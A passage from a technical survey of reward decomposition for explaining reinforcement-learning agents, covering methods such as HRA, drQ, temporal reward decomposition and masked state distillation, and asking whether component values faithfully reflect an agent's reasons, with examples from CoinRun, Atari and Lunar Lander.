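In the last row, the network recovers a gain and a loss that cancel out in the total, which Grimm and Singh's method can't do. The network can separate them because the treasure component depends mainly on where the agent and the treasure are, and the monster component on where the agent and the monster are.

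Lin, Yang and colleagues discuss the problem of adding a function to one component and subtracting it from the other. Their rules exclude the case where the first component is the whole reward plus some function of the agent's position and the second is minus that function, because the second would then use no information that the first doesn't. But the treasure and monster components both depend on the agent's position anyway, so adding a function of position to one and subtracting it from the other still uses no new information. The network came close to the true components here, but the definition alone doesn't guarantee this.

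The results were less clear in Atari games. The game Gopher gives a reward of 0.15 for filling a hole and 0.8 for catching a gopher, as scaled for training. Lin, Yang and colleagues interpret the first component as the reward for filling holes and the second as the reward for catching gophers. In their examples, however, the first component predicts 0.11 or 0.12 when the agent fills a hole and 0.21 or 0.24 when it catches a gopher. Naming this component "filling holes" would therefore be misleading, since it predicts about twice as much reward for catching a gopher.

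The order of the components is arbitrary too. In the driving game UpNDown, the first component stands for jumping on cars in one of the paper's illustrations and for hitting flags in another. Someone would have to check the names after every training run.

RD² learned faster than both Rainbow and the earlier distributional method, but faster learning isn't evidence that a person could understand its components. A related method in *IR³* (2026) splits a reward score for language models into learned features, which people must also interpret before using them in an explanation.

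### Components written by language models

A language model can read the reward code and suggest names that people understand. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, built a system that does this as part of answering questions about a trained agent. The agent controls two pumps that feed four connected water tanks, and has to keep the water in the two lower tanks at target levels. Its reward is

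r = −[ 100(error in tank 1)² + 100(error in tank 2)² + (change in pump settings)² ]

The system's language model, GPT-4.1, receives the Python code for this reward and a description of the tanks. It rewrites the function to return separate components and gives each a short name. If the new code fails to run, another copy of the model uses the error to suggest a correction. The system then simulates what the agent will do from its current state and applies the new function to the simulated steps. This forecasts each component without retraining the agent, but it requires a simulator.

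In one example, a user asked what the agent was trying to achieve in the long run. The answer was that its main goal was to reduce the error in tank 2 quickly, even though this meant incurring some penalty for changing the pump settings.

Kim and colleagues report high accuracy for other parts of the system, but they don't report how accurately it rewrites rewards. With a few examples in its prompt, GPT-4.1 assigned 97.5% of 90 test questions to the right kind of explanation, and the smallest model they tried scored 88.7%. In another test, the system wrote new control policies in response to ten requests, such as replacing the agent with a simple on-off controller, with up to ten attempts at each. Without the model that suggests corrections, it often repeated the same error and failed more often.

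The paper also describes an evaluator, another copy of the model that checks whether generated code does what the user wanted. The paper's general description says the evaluator checks both rewards and policies, but its printed instructions mention only policies. A simple way to check rewards would be to run the old and new reward functions on many recorded steps and compare the totals. This would catch missing terms and sign errors, but not misleading names or rewards placed in the wrong component.

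The water-tank reward was also an easy case because it already had three separate terms. If it had instead penalised the square of the combined error, errors of 3 and −2 would give a penalty of (3 − 2)² = 1. This expands to 9 for the first tank, 4 for the second, and −12 for their interaction. The language model would have to assign the −12 to one tank, divide it between them, or create a third component. All three choices pass the check on totals, but they give different explanations.

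Language models can also write the reward. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) argues that people should describe the behaviour they want in words and let a model turn the description into reward code. Its example is "The robots should work together efficiently without collisions." Components could take their names from the nouns and adverbs in such a request, so the explanation would use the requester's own words. But the code might define "efficiently" as using little energy when the person meant finishing quickly. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026), which studies teams of learning agents in factories, treats readable language as a feature of the interface, not as evidence that an explanation is faithful.

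### Should designers or users choose?

Because designers write the reward, they usually choose its components too. They know which events trigger each component, and each one they name corresponds to something used to train the agent. But their components may mean little to other people, and a company could hide an awkward trade-off by merging two components under a pleasant name.

Septon and colleagues suggest, as future work, asking users for the components and then formalising their answers, so that the decomposition fits how users already think about the task. This would probably make the explanations more familiar, but users may name things that the reward doesn't contain. For example, a passenger might want to know how much a self-driving car values courtesy to cyclists, when its reward covers only collisions, travel time and comfort. The designer could split collisions with cyclists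 into a separate component, but courtesy played no part in training. A program could still forecast how often the car will give way to cyclists, but that forecast would describe the car's behaviour rather than a component of the value that the car maximises.

The two approaches can be combined if designers record the reward in the smallest parts that have a clear definition and users decide how to group and name them. Regrouping needs only addition, so a mechanic and a passenger could see different explanations of the same decision without new training. If users want a distinction that the designers didn't record, a simulator can produce the forecasts afterwards, as in TalkToAgent. Users should also be able to open a group and see its parts, because an empty bar for "efficiency" could hide a gain of 5 and a loss of 5.

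## Whether component values are the agent's reasons

Clear names make an explanation readable, but they don't guarantee that it gives the agent's reasons. An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what actually produced the choice. A story can be true in every detail and still be unfaithful, if the things it mentions played no part in the choice. The argument that component values are faithful has four steps:

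1. The agent takes the action with the highest total value.
2. The total value is the sum of the component values.
3. Each component value is the agent's forecast of the reward it is named after.
4. So the differences between two actions' component values are the agent's reasons for preferring one to the other.

Step 2 is true by construction as long as the list of components is complete. The objections concern steps 1 and 3.

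### The case for faithfulness

The argument is strongest for an agent trained with drQ. To choose between its two routes, the delivery robot's program adds three numbers for each route and picks the route with the larger sum. If someone changed the short route's collision value from −4 to −3, that route's total would rise from 4 to 5, above the long route's 4.58, and the robot would take the short route instead. The collision forecast is therefore one cause of the choice. This is why Juozapaitis and colleagues build the MSX from the agent's own forecasts.

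Other explanations are less closely connected to the agent's choice. A *saliency map* highlights the parts of an image that mattered most to the agent. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in an earlier survey also called *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describe one method that blurs a patch of the image and measures how much the policy's output changes. They consider such maps insufficient because people draw highly subjective conclusions from them. If a map highlights a pedestrian, a viewer can't tell whether a taxi slowed down to avoid hitting the person or to pick them up. With separate values for collisions and fares, the viewer could tell. Milani and colleagues are also wary of systems that learn to imitate human explanations, since the results may be plausible but not valid.

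According to Septon and colleagues, saliency maps are generated after training and may not reflect what the agent learned, whereas reward decomposition is part of the agent's decision model from the start.

Timing matters less than this suggests. Blurring a patch is an experiment on the trained network, so it can uncover a real cause. Component values cover only the last step of the computation, in which the program adds them and compares the totals. A neural network produces these values, and it is as hard to interpret as any other.

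### When a separate network chooses

Step 1, taken literally, is false for actor-critic agents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook-style account from August 2026, calls the critic "a learned measuring instrument", not a second agent. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish DQN, which uses its value estimates to act, from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method that uses them only to learn. Deleting a PPO agent's critic after training would not change how the agent acts.

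The critic's forecasts may still explain why the actor learned to act as it does, but this depends on the training method. In SAC-D, the actor learns to pick actions for which the critic forecasts a high total reward, so its choices should mostly agree with the critic's forecasts. In PPO, the actor learns mainly from the rewards it received. If the critic forecasts 10 and the agent earns 12, training makes the agent's action more likely because the reward exceeded the forecast, which serves only as a baseline. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that component values have a weaker link to decisions in agents that learn from observed returns.

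*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a PPO agent whose actor and critic disagreed. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then made the wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent stood just in front of the wall, so an actor that followed the critic would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the actor walked through the wall all 114 times it got there. Someone explaining the agent's behaviour from the critic's values would have concluded that it was trying to reach the wall.

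This was one game, and a situation the agent had never faced. Training episodes ended at the coin, so neither network had learned anything about the far side of the wall. But Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) found in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* that actors and critics also pick up different information in ordinary training. They compared PPO agents that use one shared network with agents that have separate networks for the actor and critic. The separate critic network held 35% more information than the shared network about which training level the agent was in, and the separate actor network held 20% less.

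Their assembly-line example suggests why. To accept or reject a part, the actor only needs to detect whether it is defective. The critic has to forecast all the reward still to come, which also depends on how many parts are left. A component value can therefore vary for reasons that don't affect the actor's choice. Even so, the actor's separate network held 37% more information about future reward than the shared network did, nearly as large a gain as the critic's 41%.

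If the critic estimates a separate value for each action, a developer can check how often the actor's choice also has the highest total value. When it doesn't, the RDX comparing that choice with the highest-valued action sums to a negative number, so the supposed explanation on balance counts against the action the agent took.

### Forecasts added to a finished agent

Some methods don't use the critic and instead add forecasts after the agent is trained. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* trained a simulated taxi by Q-learning, then trained forecasters for six events, including picking up the passenger, refuelling, running out of fuel and getting stuck in traffic. According to the forecasts, the taxi would probably deliver its passenger without refuelling if it had 10 units of fuel, but would refuel first if it had 9. The mean squared errors against the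 exact probabilities were all below 0.001, although the largest error in a run averaged 0.78 for one event.

The policy was finished before the forecasters existed, yet the paper offers their forecasts as an answer to the question "What rewards does the policy intend to collect". The researchers could also have trained a forecaster to predict how often the taxi would pass the library. Its forecasts might have been just as accurate, but nobody would consider them reasons for the taxi's actions.

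Forecasts of drop-offs and empty tanks have a better claim to be the taxi's reasons, because training rewarded drop-offs and penalised empty tanks. If the forecasts and Q-values are all accurate, the forecasts multiplied by their rewards add up to the Q-values that the taxi compares. The forecasts then show why one action has the higher total, but the taxi stored only the totals. Similarly, someone who books the cheaper of two flights after looking only at the final prices hasn't weighed the airport taxes, even if the taxes made that flight cheaper.

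The component values that Kim and colleagues computed by simulating their water-tank controller have the same status. Towers and colleagues instead retrained existing Atari agents to give more detailed forecasts. Each new agent learned partly from the old agent's stored experience and partly by imitating the old agent's choices. The new agent's forecasts do determine its actions, but it is a different agent. Even if it scores similarly to the old one, it may choose a different action in the position someone wants explained.

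Accurate forecasts can also hide the agent's mistakes. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) trained a blackjack player on a small, fixed set of experiences, and it stopped drawing cards too early. Simulating the game shows what would really happen if the player drew another card, but not why it stopped. Yau and colleagues therefore had the program keep a running tally, for each action, of the situations expected to follow. The program updates the tally from the same experiences and by the same rule as the Q-values, so the tally contains the same errors. It showed that the player overestimated its chance of going over 21 and losing.

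If the Q-values and tallies are stored in tables and all start at zero, multiplying the tallies by the rewards gives exactly the Q-values at every stage of training. The match isn't exact for neural networks, which start from random values.

Yau and colleagues also prove that nobody can in general recover the expected outcomes from the values afterwards. In their example, two routes both lead to a reward of 2, so a value of 2 at the start doesn't reveal which route the agent will take. They conclude that explanations of this kind are impossible after training, but their proof is narrower than that, because running the agent would reveal the route. A simulation can't, however, recover the experiences that led the blackjack player to a wrong value.

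### Faithful to the choice but wrong about the future

The blackjack player's forecasts were wrong because it had too little experience. HRA's forecasts can be wrong no matter how much experience the agent has, because each component is trained as if it alone chose the later actions. Septon and colleagues trained their agents with HRA, so their claim about faithfulness should be examined more closely.

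One of their simulated cars, the Good Citizen, earned 8 points for being in the right-most lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speeding up. Suppose it is already in the right-most lane. To keep the sums short, ignore speed, other traffic and the end of the episode, let the car change lanes once per step, and set γ to 0.9. HRA's component for lane changes assumes a car that changes lanes at every later step, while its component for the right-most lane assumes one that stays there or returns at once. The actual values follow from what the car will really do:

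| Next action | Source of values | Right-most lane | Lane changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | HRA | 80 | 27 | 107 |
| Change lane | HRA | 72 | 30 | 102 |
| Stay | Actual | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Change lane | Actual | 72 | 5.7 | 77.7 |

The car compares 107 with 102 and stays in its lane. It makes the same comparison at every later step, so it never changes lanes, yet its chart has a bar of 27 points for lane changes. The RDX is also wrong, because it puts the disadvantage of staying at 3 points when the actual figure is 5.7.

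For this car, steps 1 and 2 are exactly true and step 3 is false. Septon and colleagues are right that the bars represent the decision model, since the program adds up those numbers. They also write that reward decomposition reveals which rewards the agent expects from each action, but with HRA it doesn't. They checked that HRA learned about as well as an undivided agent in the driving task, but an agent can score well with bad forecasts, as the table shows. The errors may have mattered little for their experiments, which asked people to work out the agents' priorities. But someone who used the same bars to predict whether the car would change lanes could easily get it wrong.

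Much of the confusion comes from using one explanation for several purposes. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) study how much each input feature, such as a vehicle's speed, contributes to an agent's behaviour (the action it takes), its outcomes (the reward it collects) and its predictions (estimates of those outcomes). Their earlier paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), showed that dividing a value estimate among the input features explains the estimate, but not how the agent behaves or how well it performs. The same distinction applies to reward components, though they are not input features. HRA's bars explain the car's behaviour even though they misstate its outcomes. The taxi's forecasters describe its outcomes but don't explain its behaviour, because they played no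 part in choosing its actions.

drQ removes HRA's error, but its forecasts are still estimates. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that value estimates "represent an agent's beliefs, not ground truth", and that people who rely on them for real decisions may reinforce biases or reach wrong conclusions. Their own spacecraft provides an example. Its crash component can only ever be a penalty, but after the agent had learned to land, the forecasts for that component drifted around 0 and were sometimes positive. On a chart, crashing would have looked like a small benefit.

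### When "coin" doesn't mean coins

A component's value estimate can be accurate throughout training and still depend on something other than what its name suggests. CoinRun is a good test because the coin is the only source of reward, so a decomposition would have a single component, "coin", whose value would be the critic's whole output. Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

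The "coin" component would really have measured how close the agent was to the end of the level. A developer who checked the reward log would have found nothing wrong, because every point did come from a coin. The component's forecasts would also have been right during training, when the coin was always at the end. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, which means that an agent still acts competently in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

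In another of their games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. A component called "chests" could well have assigned a high value to keys the agent didn't need, although the researchers looked only at behaviour here.

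Brown and Young (2026) tested many more agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO agents to find an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs from a set of 24, and recorded which object it reached first. For each agent, they fitted a score to every object, and the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in about 90% of pairs left out of the fitting.

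The agents tended to follow shape more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in their maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A developer can't tell from the reward alone which feature an agent has learned to follow.

Brown and Young also trained some agents on one object and then on another. Features of the first object still attracted the agents after the second stage, even when the second object lacked them. This is a problem for reward decomposition because the components are labelled only with current rewards. If an agent chooses actions by their total value, the leftover attraction must appear somewhere in the component values, but it would be wrongly labelled as the value of a current reward. In an actor-critic agent, it might affect the actor without appearing in the critic.

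### What tests can establish

The most direct way to address doubts about step 3 is to compare forecasts with observed returns, averaged over many runs. To check an RDX, a tester must also force the rejected action on the first step and let the agent choose freely afterward. This test would immediately expose the Good Citizen, because 27 points were forecast for lane changes and none were received. But the taxi's forecasters would do well on the test even though they influenced no decisions, and CoinRun's critic would do well as long as the coin stayed by the wall.

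Removing a component tests whether it affects the choice. Without its lane-change values, the Good Citizen still stays in its lane, which it values at 80, against 72 for changing lanes. Without its right-lane values, it changes lanes, which it values at 30, against 27 for staying. The right-lane component therefore determined the choice, even though the lane-change forecasts are false. In an actor-critic agent, removing part of the critic after training doesn't change the actor's behaviour, so MacGlashan and colleagues' measure of influence shows only how the critic's pull on the action would change.

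If an agent chooses by its totals and passes both tests, the conclusion in step 4 is well supported, because the agent's forecasts are accurate and determine what it does. But neither test shows what the network is responding to. To find that out, the tester has to change the environment. When the tester moves the coin to the middle of the level, the "coin" component should have its highest values near the middle if it tracks the coin, but not if it tracks the end wall.

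Developers can also prevent the problem by training agents in varied environments. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the right-most fifth of each level, and those agents could find coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) changes the training objective as well. Ordinary training maximises average reward, so an agent can get close to the maximum while failing in rare situations that separate the coin from the wall. The paper instead minimises the largest regret across all the training environments, where regret is the gap between the reward an agent earns and the most it could have earned. It proves that this rules out goal misgeneralization even when training only approximately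 reaches its objective. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, though they didn't always find the policy the theory calls for.

Each change to the environment rules out only the explanations the tester has thought of. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent ran to the end of the level, which fitted the goal of reaching the wall and the goal of moving right equally well. They could tell these goals apart only after someone thought of letting the agent walk through the wall.

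## Adding time, uncertainty and causes to the components

A component value that passes all of these tests can still leave out a lot. The −4 for collisions on the delivery robot's short route doesn't show when a collision might happen, or whether the robot faces a small risk of a bad crash or a certain light knock. It also doesn't show which object the robot might hit or where the robot is heading at the time. Researchers have found ways to add each of these details.

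### When the reward arrives

Towers and colleagues give the example of a drone that can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 point each, one per step, or up to reach a treasure chest worth 4 points. With γ = 0.95, flying down is worth 3.52 and flying up 3.26. Their method, *temporal reward decomposition*, replaces each Q-value with a list of the discounted rewards expected at each step:

- down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81
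- up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26

Both paths earn 4 points before discounting, so the drone prefers the coins only because they come sooner. In general, the list has N entries for the next N steps and one more for everything after them:

Q(s,a) = E[r₀] + γE[r₁] + … + γ^(N−1) E[r_(N−1)] + E[ Σ_{t≥N} γ^t r_t ]

To train the network, the program takes the list for the new state and the action with the highest total there. It multiplies the list by γ and moves every entry one place later, because a reward two steps from the new state is three steps from the old one. The reward just received fills the first place, and the last two entries are added together. Each entry in the old state's list is then adjusted towards the matching entry in this new list. Towers and colleagues also tried correcting only the sum, but the entries didn't converge to the right values, which is to be expected because many different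 lists have the same sum.

The longer output did not hurt play. In one training run with 25 separate steps, the retrained agents scored 399 in Breakout, 1,444 in Space Invaders and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man, compared with 387, 1,324 and 2,433 for the agents they had learned from. Training was about 10% slower.

The lists can explain small differences between actions. In Seaquest, Towers and colleagues subtracted the list for firing from the list for doing nothing. The result had one positive spike and one negative spike, and was close to zero afterwards. Doing nothing would only have delayed the reward slightly, probably because the agent would have fired a moment later anyway.

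*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* gives a formula that splits a value by time and by component at once. If R_{h,c}(s,a) is the reward of kind c expected h steps after the action, and w_c is its weight, then

Q(s,a) = Σ_h γ^h Σ_c w_c R_{h,c}(s,a)

For the delivery robot, with discounting included, the entries are:

| Route and component | Now | 1 step later | 2 steps later | 3 steps later | Sum |
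|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short: delivery | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Short: energy | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Short: collision | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Short: total | −5 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Long: delivery | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| Long: energy | −1 | −0.9 | −0.81 | 0 | −2.71 |
| Long: collision | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long: total | −1 | −0.9 | −0.81 | 7.29 | 4.58 |

The sums on the right are the component values and the two Q-values. In the RDX, the long route scores 1.71 points lower on delivery, which a reader could mistake for a higher chance of losing the parcel. The table shows that the robot makes the same delivery on the long route, but two steps later.

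Temporal policy decomposition learns these entries indirectly, by forecasting running totals of the discounted reward over the first step, the first two steps, and so on. The target for h steps is the reward received now plus γ times the forecast for h − 1 steps from the next state, assuming the policy chooses the action there. Subtracting each running total from the next and undoing the discount gives the forecast for a single step. For energy on the long route, the running totals are −1, −1.9 and −2.71, so the forecast for the third step is −0.81 ÷ 0.81 = −1 point. Each total depends only on shorter ones, so the convergence proof can work upwards from the first step. Undoing the discount magnifies errors in distant forecasts, by a factor of about eight at 20 steps if γ is 0.9. A fixed horizon also allows training with γ = 1, which avoids this magnification.

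The program also makes forecasts for actions the policy rejects, but these were less reliable in the taxi experiment. The largest errors in an event's probability averaged no more than 0.28 for chosen actions but reached the 0.78 reported earlier for rejected ones. Such large errors must have been rare, since the average errors were tiny, but someone asking about a single rejected action in a single state could still encounter one.

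One of the taxi's choices shows what the predicted times add. The taxi was low on fuel and drove south towards its passenger, with about a 50% chance of running out on the sixth step. Driving east would have led it to refuel first. The forecast risk of running out was comparable in both directions, though at different times, so the taxi chose south to avoid the longer trip and the refuelling that driving east involved. A designer who thought a 50% risk unacceptable would learn that driving east was not much safer.

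Splitting each component by time step makes the explanation longer. Six components over 30 steps make 180 entries per action, and somebody has to decide which to show. One way to shorten the list, proposed by Towers and colleagues, is to let each entry cover several steps.

### How certain the reward is

The program clipped rewards in their Atari games to at most 1 point, so Towers and colleagues interpret an expected reward of 0.9 as 90% confidence that the agent will score on that step. This works only if the reward is always either zero or one fixed amount. Even then, an expected reward of 0.3 on each of three successive steps could mean a single reward that is 90% likely but whose timing is uncertain, or three separate rewards that are each 30% likely.

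Averages also don't show whether components rise and fall together. Suppose that each day a robot has a 50% chance of earning 10 points for parcels and a 50% chance of earning 10 points for letters. If it has time for only one of the jobs, it earns 10 points every day. If both jobs depend on the same unreliable lift, it earns either 20 points or nothing. The component values are 5 and 5 in both cases. Showing the probability of each outcome for each component separately wouldn't distinguish the cases either, because each component is equally likely to be 0 or 10 in both.

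To tell the cases apart, an agent has to learn the *joint distribution*, which gives the probability of each combination of component returns. The network of Zhang and colleagues outputs 200 sample points for every action. Each point is one possible list of component returns, such as (10, 0) or (0, 10). For the target, the program takes the sample points for the best next action, multiplies them by γ, and adds the reward vector just received. It then compares the two clouds of points by their *maximum mean discrepancy*:

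MMD² = E[k(x,x′)] − 2E[k(x,y)] + E[k(y,y′)]

Here x and x′ are points from the network's cloud, y and y′ are points from the target cloud, and k is a similarity score that is high for points close together. The middle term lowers the discrepancy when the network's points are near the target's, and the first term raises it when the network's points are bunched together. With the similarity scores Zhang and colleagues use, the discrepancy is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

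They tested this in mazes where an agent moved at random and saw only an image. In one maze, collecting a red reward ruled out a green one. In another, the agent collected both colours or neither. A third had four rewards with more complicated links. In all three, the network's points closely matched samples of the true returns. The discrepancy was 0.026 with the network design they chose, but 1.541 with one adapted from an earlier method.

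A further maze shows where the joint distribution changes what an agent should do. The agent had to maximise its chance of collecting enough red, green and blue reward all at once. An agent that used the joint distribution did much better than two agents that knew only the separate distributions, one of which added the three probabilities while the other multiplied them. An invented case with two colours shows how those shortcuts fail:

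| Route | Enough red | Enough green | Sum | Product | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 1.0 | 0.25 | 50% |
| B | 60% | 60% | 1.2 | 0.36 | 20% |

On route A the two rewards always come together, while on route B getting one usually means not getting the other. Both shortcuts result in choosing route B, although route A is more than twice as likely to meet the requirement. The same problem arose with the two neighbourhoods that shared ten parcels, and their average daily minimum can be calculated from the joint distribution.

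Zhang and colleagues aimed to improve performance, not to explain the agent, and the gains were modest. Across six Atari games, their agent matched or beat HRA, but in several it did no better than an agent that learned only the distribution of the total. The clouds of points also wouldn't always show the agent's reasons. Outside the maze with requirements, the agent still chose the action with the highest average total, so it would be indifferent between a steady 10 points and an even chance of 20 or nothing. A user could correctly learn about the gamble from a chart, but couldn't conclude from it that the agent had taken the risk into account.

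The points also describe only the randomness in the task. A network with too little experience may place them close together around the wrong value, which makes the forecast look certain. The paper on temporal policy decomposition proposes, as future work, adding intervals that show how far off a forecast might be.

### Which parts of the state lie behind a component

A saliency map can be drawn for any output of a network, so splitting the output into components gives more specific maps. Towers and colleagues used GradCAM, which measures how strongly each region of an image affects a chosen output. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks, the reward forecast for the next step depended mostly on the ball, while the forecast for 40 steps ahead depended more on the remaining bricks.

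Lu and colleagues did the same for components in Gopher and got a less sensible result. The player had just filled a hole, and the map for the hole-filling component highlighted the scoreboard, which is an effect of the reward instead of its cause. When they also trained the agent to predict each immediate reward, the map for that prediction highlighted the ground and the player's body, which was closer to the cause but still imprecise.

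Their own method, *causal state distillation*, trains the network to separate the relevant parts of the state. For each component i, a mask m_i keeps some of the network's encoding of the state, ψ(s), and suppresses the rest. A reward model R predicts the component from what is left. Training enforces the three criteria described earlier: sufficiency, sparsity (nothing superfluous) and orthogonality (little overlap between masks). For sufficiency, the predictions must add up to the observed reward r, so training minimises ‖ Σ_i R(m_i ψ(s), a) − r ‖. The encoding should also stay the same when something irrelevant changes, so training alters the image, for example around the scoreboard, and favours similar encodings before and after.

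R-Mask uses the masks only to predict rewards, and the agent learns from the total reward how to split it into components. In Q-Mask, the component rewards are known, and the agent must also compute each component's value from the masked state, so whatever a mask removes can't influence that component.

R-Mask produced the clearer pictures. In Ms. Pac-Man, one mask followed the ghosts, another the energy pills and a third the dots. But the agent still chose its actions from the whole image, so Lu and colleagues checked how often it would have chosen the same action from the masked one. The actions matched 85% of the time in Gopher but only 66% in Ms. Pac-Man. Without the penalties for sparsity and orthogonality, the figure for Ms. Pac-Man rose to 88%, so the penalties had made the masks leave out things that mattered to the agent's choices in that game.

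Q-Mask rules out this mismatch but lowers the agent's performance. In Ms. Pac-Man, its masks removed nearly everything by the paper's own measure, and the agent scored 19.8, compared with 29.9 without the two penalties. In a small treasure-and-monster task where the true causes were known, Q-Mask's masks were closer to the truth than R-Mask's. The orthogonality scores are harder to use because the paper describes higher values as better in one place and worse in another.

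These experiments support a weaker claim than the word "causal" implies. The method assumes that the reward has several sources and that someone can say beforehand what is irrelevant. It also has trouble when the sources depend on each other, as in Ms. Pac-Man, where eating ghosts requires an energy pill first. A mask can also satisfy the first three aims by picking out something that merely accompanies the reward. In CoinRun's training levels, the end wall predicts the 10 points as well as the coin does, so a mask for "coin" could pick out the wall instead. Altering the wall would test for this, but only someone who already suspected the wall would think to do it.

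### Which goal the agent is pursuing

When several plans are equally good, even accurate components can be hard to interpret. In *Hierarchical goals contextualize local reward decomposition explanations*, Rietz, Magg and colleagues (2022) used drQ to train an agent to visit a left target and a right target in either order. An obstacle stood in the way of the left target. The reward had a navigation component and an obstacle component.

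From the middle of the arena, the agent slightly preferred to move right, and its obstacle values were small. It could have been heading for the right-hand target, where the obstacle hardly matters, or stepping back before going around the obstacle to the left. Someone supervising a real robot would want to know which before it got close.

Rietz and colleagues therefore split the agent into two controllers. The higher-level controller picks one of 121 points in the arena as the current goal, and the lower-level controller has about ten steps to reach it. The lower-level controller's component values Q_c(s,a,g) depend on the goal g as well as the state s and action a. The explanation shows the goal alongside the components.

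The comparison used two goals with the agent in the same position. When the obstacle lay between the agent and its goal, the agent moved down to avoid it, and the RDX showed that the obstacle component decided the choice. When the goal was on the open side, the agent moved right for navigation. Moving right led to the same place in both cases, but its obstacle value was ten times larger under the first goal, entirely because of where the agent would go next.

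Forecasts of which target the agent will reach first, and when, would also answer the question here, so it is too strong to call goals or some similar context "strictly necessary" when a task has several optimal policies. Goals do have the advantage of being part of how the agent chooses, since it acts on them.

The higher-level controller in the experiment had a single undivided reward, so the explanation shows what the goal is but not why the agent chose it. The lower-level values count rewards only up to the current goal, so the chart shows no penalty for a step that makes the next goal harder to reach. *A compact, hierarchical Q-function decomposition (2012)* describes an older scheme that adds a separate term for rewards after the current subtask ends, but warns that this term may be very difficult to learn because it depends on so much else. Rietz and colleagues designed their goals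 by hand and did not test the explanations on users.

They also found that the agent's obstacle values were still changing drastically long after it began succeeding almost every time, a problem that affects component values in general. A developer who stopped training once the success rate levelled off could have got very different charts depending on when they stopped. A small obstacle value is also ambiguous, because the agent may have learned to avoid the obstacle or may not yet have learned that it is dangerous.

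### Forecasting features instead of rewards

All these methods need a reward with parts, which a game that rewards only winning doesn't have. The agents of Lin and colleagues avoid this problem because they forecast named features, such as damage to each base, instead of rewards. The model is called *embedded self-prediction*:

Q(s,a) = C( Q_F(s,a) )

Q_F is the list of forecasts, one for each feature's discounted total, and C is a second network that combines them. Ordinary reward decomposition is the special case where the features are the component rewards and C adds them up.

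The agent chooses its actions by Q, so the forecasts describe behaviour that depends on the forecasts themselves. Training therefore uses two separate updates. The first moves the forecasts towards the features just observed plus the discounted forecasts for the best next action, as in drQ. The second moves the combining network towards the usual Q-learning target without changing the forecasts. Otherwise, training could turn a forecast of damage into whatever number best predicted winning. Lin and colleagues prove that a tabular version reaches the optimal policy, with forecasts as accurate as desired, if the features are informative enough and the program updates its targets rarely enough.

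In Lunar Lander and in CartPole, a game of balancing a pole on a cart, the agents eventually performed as well as ordinary deep Q-networks. In Tug of War, a strategy game that the researchers built in StarCraft 2, an agent with 17 features won nearly every game. A network of the same shape that was not trained on the features failed to learn, probably because all its information had to pass through 17 numbers with no assigned meaning.

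One drawback of this flexibility is that the combining network receives only averages. It can't distinguish a base that will certainly lose half its health from one that is equally likely to be destroyed or unharmed, unless another feature separates the two cases. Lin and colleagues included features for how the game ends, which helps because the average of each one is the probability of that ending.

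The differences for each component also no longer add up across comparisons. In the warehouse that multiplies parcels by the share intact, the advantage of the plan with 10 parcels at 80% over the one with 6 at 90% was 3.4 for parcels and −0.8 for care. The second plan's advantage over a third, with 5 parcels at 60%, is 0.75 for parcels and 1.65 for care. Adding these gives 4.15 for parcels and 0.85 for care, but comparing the first plan with the third directly gives 3.5 and 1.5. Both methods give the correct total difference of 5. With a weighted sum, the figures for each component would have matched too.

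Even so, the explanations exposed mistakes. When the cart in CartPole was close to the right-hand edge, the agent pushed it left, and the MSX gave the cart's position as the reason. In the mirror-image state, the agent again pushed left, towards the nearby edge, and the MSX gave the pole's angle as the reason. The agent had evidently not learned how dangerous the left edge was.

In Tug of War, an opponent the agent had never faced attacked its lower base. The agent could afford a proper defence but added only one building and lost. Its forecasts showed that a larger purchase would have defended the base, but the MSX showed that the damage the agent expected to do later in the upper lane outweighed this benefit. The opponent it had trained against had never beaten it with such an attack, so Lin and colleagues suggest training against more varied opponents.

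## What developers have found by reading components

Several research groups have tested component values as a debugging tool in Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game from earlier examples. The game is small, and its reward already comes in parts. To show how their explanations could help developers, Juozapaitis and colleagues built an interface for stepping through a recorded Lunar Lander flight. At any point, a developer can view the component values of every action, along with the RDX and MSX for any two actions.

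### Surprises in Lunar Lander

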